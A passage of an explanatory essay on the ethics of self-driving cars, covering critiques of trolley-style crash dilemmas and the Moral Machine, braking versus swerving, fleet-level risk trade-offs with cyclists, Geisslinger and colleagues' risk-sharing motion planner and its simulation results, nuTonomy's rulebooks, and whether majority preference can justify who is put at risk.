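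*CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to the driving task, since a model could match every average in the Moral Machine and still overtake a cyclist as an oncoming car approaches. The test shows a vision-language model a scene, such as a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal, and varies how soon an oncoming car will arrive, whether another vehicle is waiting behind and how urgent the passenger's trip is. Researchers can then compare the model's decisions with and without a list of human reasons in the prompt to check whether those reasons affect what it does.

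## Whether crash dilemmas resemble real driving

Some critics think that people's answers to crash dilemmas should not be programmed into cars, however carefully researchers collect and combine them. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), by the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues, argues that such dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. The objection combines claims about rarity, uncertainty, perception, braking and software faults, some much stronger than others.

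### How often a car would have to choose a victim

Developers tend to say that crash dilemmas rarely or never occur in real driving. David Twohig, an engineer who used to work at Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth in August 2026, according to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article in the French car magazine Caradisiac. The magazine summarises his view as being that an automated car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident, then adds "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022) reports a more cautious view among the major companies, which expect accidents to fall to zero eventually but accept that for now any automated car may face a rare unavoidable collision.

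Twohig's claim is too strong. A careful car can prevent many emergencies by slowing down wherever parked vehicles block its view, but it cannot control other drivers. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a heavy lorry that suddenly leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking.

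*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's 2018 argument that cars are unlikely to face dilemmas, in which they cannot avoid a crash but can still control whom they hit. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma. At high speed a crash may be unavoidable, but the car probably lacks the control to choose. These limits make dilemmas less likely but do not rule them out. In one example Keeling cites, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

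Crash dilemmas could be rare per mile and still happen many times a year, because people drive so much. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* quotes an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a dilemma arose only once every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. At one dilemma per 12 billion miles, the country would have had about 275 that year, fewer than one for every hundred deaths.

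That rate is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have published a measured one, and driverless cars have not yet driven far enough to measure one. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was drawing lessons from its first 200 million autonomous miles. At one dilemma per 12 billion miles, the chance that Waymo's cars met even one in that distance is about 1 in 60. If they met none, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one per 67 million miles. A rate just below that would mean nearly 180,000 dilemmas a year worldwide.

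Incident reports do not settle the matter either. Defant lists the kinds of failure that make headlines, such as a robotaxi that stops awkwardly, gets confused near a construction zone, passes a stopped school bus or strikes a child who runs into the street. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into…* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a June 2026 crash in London, in which a Waymo taxi turning right off the Old Kent Road collided with an oncoming motorbike. None of these events appears to involve a choice between victims, but a crash report shows whom a car hit and usually not whom it would have hit on another path. To count dilemmas, investigators would need the motion planner's record of the paths it rejected and the risks it assigned to them.

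### What the car does not know

Nyholm and Smids return to their lorry example to show how much the short description leaves out. The car may be able to identify the type of lorry and its empty weight, but not the weight of its load. The lorry driver might steer back, or brake half a second before the impact. A slippery road would lengthen the car's own stopping distance. The passengers' chances of surviving depend on their age and health, and on whether they are wearing seat belts. The man on the pavement might jump out of the way. The car can only estimate all this, and the estimates can change the moral verdict. Many people would refuse to kill the man to save five passengers, but might accept exposing him to a 1% risk of death.

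The Moral Machine removed these uncertainties. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) quotes the Moral Machine's researchers acknowledging that the site assumed 100% certainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), another dilemma survey, concedes that its scenarios exaggerate the decisions cars will face in everyday traffic.

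Survey respondents also make one decision per scenario, whereas a car makes a long series of them. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* stresses that each decision depends on several overlapping probabilities in a scene that keeps changing. In the street scene from the first section, the planner would recalculate many times while the child stepped out. If she stopped, the conflict between her safety and the cyclist's would disappear.

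The most serious problem with the Moral Machine's list of attributes is perception. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, states that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Four of the website's nine attributes (age, gender, fitness and status) depend on recognising such characteristics, and a fifth depends on an accurate count. Better vision software could improve the detection of age, but it would help less with social status, because an off-duty doctor looks like anybody else.

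It is hard for a car to tell even whether someone is obeying the law. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, has discussed a cyclist who rides through a red light in front of an automated car. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) notes that nearly a dozen American states allow cyclists to do this if they slow down and check that it is safe. A car that gives less weight to the risk to rule-breakers, as the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues can, would have to know the local law and judge whether the cyclist had slowed down enough.

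Poor perception can also produce unequal treatment that nobody chose. Hölzer notes that sensors detect children less reliably because children are small, and that training data may contain few examples of some groups. So a car whose designers never considered age could still protect adults better than children. A developer who checks only the overall detection rate may also miss differences by skin tone or body size, which is a reason to test detection separately for each group. Survey answers about whom to save would not help with this testing.

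### Braking and the danger of a dilemma mode

A car that knows so little should perhaps brake. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that in a real dilemma, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Part of her argument is that tyres have limited grip, and steering uses some of the grip that braking needs.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h with an obstacle six metres ahead, on a road where full braking slows it at 0.8 g. If it brakes in a straight line, it reaches the obstacle at about 20 km/h. If it instead uses 60% of its grip to turn, it has 80% left for braking, because the two forces combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). After six metres it is still travelling at about 25 km/h, with over 60% more energy than if it had braked in a straight line, and it is heading towards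 something it may have had less time to examine.

The argument is weaker at high speed if the next lane is empty. At 110 km/h, the same car needs about 60 metres to stop but, in the simplest calculation, only about 22 metres to move two metres sideways. A swerve could then avoid the crash, but a car with an empty lane beside it is not in a dilemma. Hölzer explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, allows a swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking, does not cause another collision and does not force a car in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. He concludes that braking should be the default until cars can predict the results of a swerve much better.

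A braking rule still determines who gets hurt, because the danger stays with whoever is in front of the car. But the rule has the advantage of needing no information about who that person is. Braking also resembles staying on course, the most popular impartial rule in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

Software that switches to a special mode when it detects a dilemma would create a further danger, because it would sometimes mistake an ordinary emergency for a dilemma. Suppose that real dilemmas occur once every 100 million miles, and ordinary emergencies, in which braking is enough, once every 10,000 miles. There would be 10,000 ordinary emergencies for each dilemma. A detector that recognised 99% of dilemmas and mistook 1% of ordinary emergencies for dilemmas would activate wrongly about 100 times for each time it activated correctly. Each time it activated wrongly, the car might choose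 a victim when it could have stopped without hurting anyone.

These figures are invented, but any detector with more false alarms than real dilemmas has the same problem. Road testing could not show that the mode worked either, since a test fleet might never meet a dilemma. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios, "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and added that a car on the road has no refresh button. He was warning about competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems, but the warning applies equally to software that would act after wrongly classifying a death as unavoidable.

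### What idealised cases are for

Keeling defends trolley cases without claiming that cars will meet them. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which assumes gas particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still describes many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case holds everything else constant to show whether one feature of an action makes a moral difference. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* also denies that unrealistic cases are useless just because they are unrealistic. It argues that a critic has to identify a difference between unrealistic and realistic cases that makes a verdict on one inapplicable to the other.

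One of Keeling's examples is close to real traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case he will hit the crowd and kill several people, or it can accelerate into him, killing him but protecting them. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, the number of deaths cannot be all that matters, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it may matter too.

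He directs this example at an early version of the paper by De Freitas and colleagues, which said that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. They could accept his verdict on the motorcyclist, since a main goal need not be the only thing that matters. But the example counts against any cost function that only adds up expected harm, including the collective cost from the first section, because a car that minimized that cost would ram the motorcyclist.

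Keeling's reply to the problem of uncertainty uses a standard formula from decision theory:

expected value of an action = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × value of the outcome)

Nyholm and Smids call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers that nobody can calculate an expected value before deciding what is valuable. On this view, sensors and prediction software supply the probabilities, and trolley cases help people decide what to value.

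In the lorry case, suppose someone thinks that killing a pedestrian is ten times as bad as letting a passenger die. If all the outcomes are certain, swerving has a badness of 10 and staying has a badness of 5, so the car should stay. If swerving has only a 1% chance of killing the pedestrian, its expected badness falls to 0.1 and the car should swerve. The same values produce both verdicts, so the change that Nyholm and Smids describe is no problem for Keeling.

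A harder test would be to reduce both risks. Suppose the pedestrian would face a 1% risk of death if the car swerves, and each of the five passengers would face a 1% risk if it stays. The formula gives an expected harm of 0.1 for swerving and 0.05 for staying, so the car should still stay, as it should when the deaths are certain. If people would accept the swerve here but not when death is certain, their answers to dilemmas with certain deaths would not give a planner the right values. Researchers could check this by asking the same people both questions.

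Keeling concedes that the critics' objection is "decisive" against algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs and return crash instructions. Such algorithms require information the car does not have, such as the number of people involved. They also consist of explicit rules, which fit poorly with software that learns its behaviour. This second problem has lost some force, since the Ethical Decision Head was a neural network that learned from comparisons of crashes, but the lack of information affects that system as much as any list of rules. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, likewise argues that using dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms misapplies the thought experiments. A high score on a set of dilemmas would therefore not show that a car was ready to make ethical choices in traffic.

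Keeling wants to use trolley cases to work out which considerations matter. Engineers, philosophers and other affected groups would discuss the resulting account while designing the car. This gives trolley cases a more modest role than the voting systems give to people's answers. This use of the cases also relies on comparing them and giving reasons, which a count of clicks does not provide.

### A dilemma spread across a fleet

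In 2019, three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, offered a different reply, the "statistical trolley problem", in which no single car has to choose a victim. Small differences in driving slightly change each person's risk, and over millions of journeys they change how many people in each group die. The researchers compared this to bull bars, the rigid metal guards on the front of some vehicles. Bull bars make collisions more dangerous for pedestrians, though a driver who fits them is not deciding to kill anybody.

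Imagine a fleet whose cars drive between a lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other 100 million times a year. The company can program the cars to keep to the middle of the gap or to drive 20 centimetres to either side. With invented figures, the yearly deaths might be:

| Position in the gap | Deaths in the cars | Cyclists' deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm closer to the lorry | 10 | 3 | 13 |
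| Middle | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 cm closer to the cyclist | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Moving from the middle towards the cyclists saves three people in the cars but kills two cyclists. Total deaths fall by one, so a company that minimised deaths would make the change and could truthfully report a safer fleet. Hölzer warns that a system that reduces crashes may also shift danger in this way, from people in vehicles to more vulnerable road users.

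Any position implies a view about how the two groups' lives compare. If a cyclist's death counts as much as *w* deaths in the cars, the weighted risk is 6 + 4*w* in the middle and 3 + 6*w* closer to the cyclist, so the middle is better when *w* is above 1.5. By the same calculation, driving closer to the lorry becomes best only when *w* is above 4. A company that keeps its cars in the middle is therefore acting as if *w* were between 1.5 and 4, even if nobody there has discussed the number. Someone might defend a value above 1 on the grounds that the car creates the danger and its passengers benefit from the journey.

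This reply defeats the argument from rarity, because cars pass cyclists all the time. The arguments about braking and false alarms do not apply either, since the car chooses its position before any emergency and needs no special mode to do so. The car has to distinguish a cyclist from a lorry, but not a doctor from a homeless person. The company is choosing between risks, so the problem already includes uncertainty.

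However, the reply does not justify using the Moral Machine's answers to program cars. The critics' arguments still hold against programming cars with preferences about age, gender or status, and against treating a choice between certain deaths as an instruction for an emergency. People's choices about who should die in a hypothetical crash are also of very little use in deciding how much room a car should give a cyclist.

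As an alternative, De Freitas and five colleagues proposed in 2021 that cars should behave in ways that are safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, according to the summary in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas*. These are sensible requirements for everyday driving, but all three positions in the table could meet them. The list does not define "safe". The cars should move towards the cyclists if it means the fewest deaths, but not if it means avoiding adding to one person's danger to protect another.

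The effect would also be hard to find in crash records. Each pass in the middle carries a 4 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist, and moving closer raises it to 6 in 100 million. For a smaller fleet that makes a million such passes a year, moving closer would cause an average of one additional cyclist death every 50 years. The company would have to estimate the change from near misses and simulations, and that estimate may be wrong. The difference may be small compared with what better driving can achieve, as it was in Li and Okhrin's simulations.

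Researchers have begun to study more ordinary driving decisions. NC State University (2025) announced a study of low-stakes traffic situations, which its researchers call underexplored, and *Goodness behind a wheel* examines moral judgements in realistic traffic simulations. A survey about the fleet in the table could ask whether people would accept two more cyclists' deaths a year to prevent three deaths in cars, and whether their answer would change if the cars could slow down behind cyclists instead.

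## Sharing risk among road users in the motion planner

A company whose cars pass closer to cyclists than to lorries is distributing risk among road users, even if no one there meant to. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted engineers to make that decision openly. Their planner, described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, turns five ethical principles into formulas: lowest total risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and maximum acceptable risk. They chose these principles to fit recommendations from the European Commission's expert group.

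### A risk for each person on each path

The planner starts by generating candidate paths for the next two seconds. Each path is a smooth curve from the car's present state to a possible end state, and the end states vary in speed and in how far the car is to the left or right of its route. Geisslinger (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, that looking further ahead took more computing time without improving the results much. The planner is meant to start again ten times a second, so the car follows only the beginning of any path.

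A neural network predicts where other vehicles will go from up to two seconds of each one's past movement, the positions of others nearby and a map. For every tenth of a second ahead, it gives a bell curve of each vehicle's possible positions. The probability of a collision at that moment is the share of the curve that overlaps the car's planned outline. For example, if 3% of another road user's curve for 1.2 seconds ahead lies inside the space the car would then occupy, the probability is 0.03.

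Multiplying this probability, p, by the estimated harm, H, gives the risk at that moment. The planner keeps the highest value along the path:

R = maximum over time of (p × H)

Adding up the risk at every moment would count the same danger many times, because a cyclist who is in the way at 1.2 seconds is probably still in the way at 1.3. Keeping only the maximum undercounts the risk when the car has two separate chances to hit the same person.

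These probabilities account for uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether the sensors have detected them. The bell curves also assign some probability to places where nobody can drive. Geisslinger points out that this makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision on the road.

### What counts as harm

To estimate harm, the planner calculates how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is:

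Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car moving at 12 m/s hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The square root gives their closing speed, 7 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 6.6 m/s (1,500/1,590 × 7) and the car's by only 0.4 m/s.

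A second formula turns this change into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The team fitted the constants to American crash records. c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve that rises faster than the one for people inside vehicles, because nothing protects them.

H is the estimated probability of an injury rated 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. Defining H this way is an ethical choice as well as a technical one. A serious injury that heals and a death both pass the threshold, so the formula does not distinguish between them. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The planner also cannot determine how many people are in another vehicle, so a full minibus counts as one road user.

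In the crash records, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner that learned this difference would favor hitting the passenger's side, so the team treated the two sides as equal.

### Five principles as formulas

Four of the principles form the risk cost, a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

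| Principle | Term | Formula for n road users |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | J_B | (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n |
| Equal treatment | J_E | Average of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs |
| Priority for the worst-off | J_M | (largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 |
| Responsibility | J_R | r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 to just under 1 |

Maximum acceptable risk is a limit rather than a term in the sum. The planner discards any path with R above R_max if at least one path stays within the limit. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no limit but stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking or safe distances.

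Geisslinger combines the principles because each can give a strange answer alone. A planner that only minimised total risk would expose one person to a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0 (a total risk of 0.50), rather than expose two people to a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6 (a total risk of 0.60). A planner that only equalised risk would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats them identically. A planner that only prioritised the worst-off would consider how bad the worst harm could be but not how likely it was, so it would choose two certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over two harms of 1.0 that each had a 50% chance of happening.

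The responsibility term reduces the weight of anyone who creates danger. The software calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a collision could only happen outside a person's area, that person is responsible for avoiding it and gets a higher r. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small r, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road than bicycles do.

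The responsibility term is flawed as printed in the 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues, which divides total risk by the number of road users, n, but does not divide the responsibility term. With two road users, a person's risk therefore has a weight of w_B × (0.5 − r). If r is 0.6, that weight is negative, and the two terms together would reward the car for putting the rule-breaker in more danger. Geisslinger warns of this possibility in his thesis and divides both terms by n, so the weight becomes w_B × (1 − r)/n, which is always positive.

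### Passing a cyclist

An example with invented numbers shows how the principles can conflict. A car can either pass close to a cyclist or move out towards an oncoming lorry. The example leaves out the lorry driver, who is well protected. Each risk is a probability times a harm.

| | Pass close | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.020 × 0.50 = 0.0100 | 0.010 × 0.25 = 0.0025 |
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0.020 × 0.01 = 0.0002 | 0.020 × 0.40 = 0.0080 |
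| Total risk | 0.0102 | 0.0105 |
| Difference between the two risks | 0.0098 | 0.0055 |
| Largest possible harm | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Passing close has the lower total risk. Moving out is better for the worst-off because it lowers the largest possible harm from 0.50 to 0.40, and it also divides the risk more equally.

Most people would probably take "worst-off" to mean the person with the highest risk. Moving out is also the better choice by that measure, since it lowers the highest risk from 0.0100 to 0.0080. But the planner's formula leaves out probability, which can reverse the result. If the lorry were faster but half as likely to hit the car, the occupant's risk would be 0.010 × 0.80, which is still 0.0080. Nobody's risk would change, but the largest possible harm from moving out would rise to 0.80, so the formula would rank passing close as better.

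Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the same journal. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Conflict between principles is not enough reason to reject the planner, because the weighted sum is there to settle such conflicts. The objection about context is harder to answer, because the worst-off term goes back to the American philosopher John Rawls, who was asking how a society should operate, not how to plan a car's next two seconds of driving.

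The weights decide which principle prevails. In the example with the slower lorry, moving out adds 0.00015 to the average risk and reduces the difference in risk by 0.0043. If only total risk and equal treatment count, the car moves out when equal treatment has more than about 3.4% of the weight. An engineer who raised that weight from 2% to 5% would therefore make the car move towards the lorry instead of passing the cyclist without moving out, though either value would look like ordinary tuning in the code.

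The harm model can also change which path the car takes. When the planner counts only total risk, the car passes close to the cyclist. If the estimate of harm to cyclists rises by 5% on both paths, the total risk becomes 0.0107 for passing close and 0.0106 for moving out, so the car moves out. Fitting the injury curve can therefore affect the cyclist's safety as much as choosing the principles.

Both paths are much too dangerous. Each exceeds even the loosest risk limit in Geisslinger's main tests, which used limits between one in a thousand and one in a million. A car with room to wait behind the cyclist would have to wait.

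### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their original simulations. For his thesis, Geisslinger tried to get weights from the public with an online survey. Each of its nine questions described two strangers and two ways of dividing risk between them, without mentioning traffic.

In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unhurt. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the choice doesn't depend on how much weight someone gives to total risk. Option B divides the risk more equally, but the worst possible harm is smaller in option A. Both advantages are 0.4, so someone who picks A must give more weight to reducing the worst harm than to equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights,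 and after nine answers the software takes the centre of the remaining combinations.

On average, the 247 participants gave 53% of the weight to minimizing total risk, 35% to protecting the worst-off and 12% to equal treatment. For about 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected if people answered at random. The three principles describe these participants' choices fairly well. But the participants were mostly young men from Germany, and they disagreed widely, especially about the worst-off. Geisslinger was looking for a consensus and calls the average a compromise.

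Using the survey's weights in a car also raises problems. Participants read that a harm of 0.6 meant an injury of a certain severity, but in the planner it means a 60% chance of a serious injury. The survey also used the largest harm unchanged, while the planner raises it to the power γ. The worst-off term leaves out the small probabilities that keep the other terms low, so without this exponent it would be much larger than they are. Geisslinger set γ to bring the terms to a similar size, but its value can determine what the car does. In the example with the faster lorry and the survey's weights, the car passes close to the cyclist if γ is 20 and moves out if γ is 40.

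The survey did not ask how much risk is acceptable to save time. Geisslinger set the balance between risk and speed by experiment, and it changes with the number of people nearby. A risk of 0.01 to a cyclist adds 0.005 to the average when the planner averages over two road users, but only 0.001 when it averages over ten, while the penalty for a delay stays the same. If this were the only risk term, a car on a busy street would put the cyclist in more danger to save the same amount of time.

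### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which had no risk term. They ran the planners on 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenes came from recorded traffic and others were designed to be difficult. In a 2023 competition using CommonRoad scenes, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenes in one round and 50% in the other.

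The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team could not test the responsibility principle. The original paper shows its results as charts, but Geisslinger's thesis gives numerical results for the survey's weights and for each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes, to which a crash that was certain to injure someone seriously would add 1.

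| Planner | The car | All other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people (part of the previous column) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Lowest total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
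| Priority for the worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the standard one, and the ethical planner caused only another 2% less than the selfish one.

With the ethical planner, harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the car, whose own harm rose by 0.51. But harm to people in other vehicles also appears to have risen. Subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the table's total for everyone outside the car leaves 3.16 for the selfish planner and 4.23 for the ethical one. That increase of 1.07 is about twice the car's.

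Minimising total risk alone did slightly better than the mixture for the car, for other road users as a whole and in total. The mixture did better only for pedestrians and cyclists (1.50 against 1.58). Equal treatment protected them best but left the car much worse off. Giving priority to the worst-off did worse than selfishness for every group, including the pedestrians and cyclists it might seem designed to help. The likely reason is that it ignores probability, so the planner may avoid a terrible but very unlikely crash by steering into a milder and much more likely one.

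The smaller differences may be due to chance. The selfish and ethical totals differ by 0.33 over 2,000 scenes, equivalent to a third of one certain serious injury, and Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had few accidents to analyse. The ethical and selfish paths were also hard to tell apart in any single scene, so an inspector watching the car drive would probably not notice which planner it was using.

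Limiting acceptable risk to one in 100,000 reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the reduction achieved by replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. Each group's share of the harm stayed roughly the same. A stricter limit of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger thinks the total rose because the simulated traffic does not react, so a car that slows down or stops can cause a crash that a real driver would avoid.

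### Road tests and later planners

The Technical University of Munich announced in a press release, *Autonomous driving* (2023), that the team would test the software on public roads in EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. Geisslinger still described this as future work in the thesis he submitted that October.

The prototype was still too slow for the road. On a laptop, evaluating a path took about 2.7 milliseconds, more than half of it spent estimating risk and responsibility. Predicting the other road users' movements and working out where they could legally go took another 107 milliseconds. With 100 candidate paths, each round of planning would take nearly 0.4 seconds, about four times the 0.1 seconds available. Computers can evaluate many paths at once, so faster code and hardware could probably close the gap. The ethical formulas themselves account for about 0.1% of the added computing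 time.

Later planners have kept the idea of risk but changed other parts. Li and Okhrin based the ethical cost in their driving policy on Geisslinger and colleagues' definition of risk. They used the actual paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random noise added, instead of predicting them. A car on the road has no access to these future paths, so the policy's results for the most vulnerable road users may be too optimistic.

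*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* objects that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate risk only from the car's point of view, ignoring differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party and how well each can predict the other. The objection about harm is unfair, because their formula gives a cyclist and a car very different harm figures, but the one about prediction is sound. If an autonomous car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may be confident about where both vehicles will go, but the other driver may not know the car is there.

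The 2026 planner therefore estimates how predictable the car is to everyone else. In one simulated merge, the car sped up into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its path well and waited for a wider gap when they could not. Across 683 scenes, the collective version of this planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% compared with the egoistic version, but raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it put the car in so much danger.

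These results depend on how much other drivers know about the car's plans, which is hard to measure. The researchers set it by hand at three levels, and their simulated traffic did not react to the car.

### Rules that a car may not trade

In a weighted sum, a big enough benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method that forbids some of these trades. They worked at nuTonomy, which was developing self-driving cars, and report using the method in its software.

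A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The score could be the time the car spends above the speed limit, or the energy of the impact in a collision with a person. If the rules form a single list, the planner compares two paths on the highest rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Because the collision rule ranks above the lane rule, the car may then cross a solid line to avoid hitting an obstacle, but it may never accept a worse collision to stay in its lane.

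A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. Path x is then at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranking rule that x breaks less badly. For some pairs of paths, neither is better under this definition, so manufacturers are free to choose between them.

If a rulebook ranks the cyclist's risk above the occupant's, the car in the earlier example moves out because doing so reduces the cyclist's risk from 0.0100 to 0.0025. The occupant's risk has no effect on the choice. The car would still move out if passing close gave the cyclist a risk of only 0.0026. That would reduce the cyclist's risk by 0.0001 and increase the occupant's by 0.0078, 78 times as much.

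Engineers can soften this with a threshold. If the rule counts risk to the cyclist only above 0.0030, both paths comply, so the car chooses the one with less risk to the occupant and passes close to the cyclist. But someone has to choose the threshold, and it expresses a moral preference just as a weight does. The maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a similar rule, ranked above a weighted sum.

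The order of the rules matters even more. In a test with the planner for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe research car, Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. Both were moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not brake in time. With one rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the team gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane and accepted a faster crash with the vehicle driving the wrong way.

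That ranking puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing harm, however large the difference in harm. It might suit a company that expects to be sued, but the people in both vehicles would have reason to prefer the less harmful crash. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, responsibility only reduces the weight given to a person's risk, so a large enough difference in harm can still outweigh responsibility.

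Rulebooks can still involve weights, because engineers can give two rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code, but they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Many trade-offs would then be between rules of similar rank, so engineers may often need to use weights.

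Censi and colleagues always rank human safety first but treat almost everything below it as open to discussion. They think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate.

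## Whether majority preference can justify who is put at risk

Geisslinger's survey and the public debate that Censi and colleagues call for are both based on the assumption that the public's view has some moral authority. To test that assumption, suppose the measurement problems are solved, so that everyone has answered, their answers are stable, and the preference model reproduces them exactly.

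In a hypothetical case, a car's brakes fail and it will kill either a 10-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, both crossing legally. 75% of the public would spare the girl, so the car hits the woman. When her family asks why, the manufacturer replies that three-quarters of the public wanted this.

### Reasons to follow the public

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that, without agreed principles to program, designers need an "approximation as agreed upon by society", a phrase they take from earlier work on fairness in machine learning. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that handing the decision to philosophers would not remove the need for intuitions. Moral theories rest partly on intuitions about cases, so designers would be relying on the intuitions of a small and unusual group. There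 is evidence that the wording of a case sways philosophers too.

This argument weakens the experts' claim to decide, but it does not show that the majority is right. If nobody knows whether the car should spare the girl, the 75% do not know either. A vote might still be the fairest way to settle a question that somebody has to settle, but its authority would then come from the fairness of the procedure rather than the wisdom of the voters.

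Some advocates think the voters would be wise. Noothigattu and colleagues quote the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his co-authors, who suggest that combining many people's views could cancel out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the logic in 1785. If each person has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer and they err independently, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

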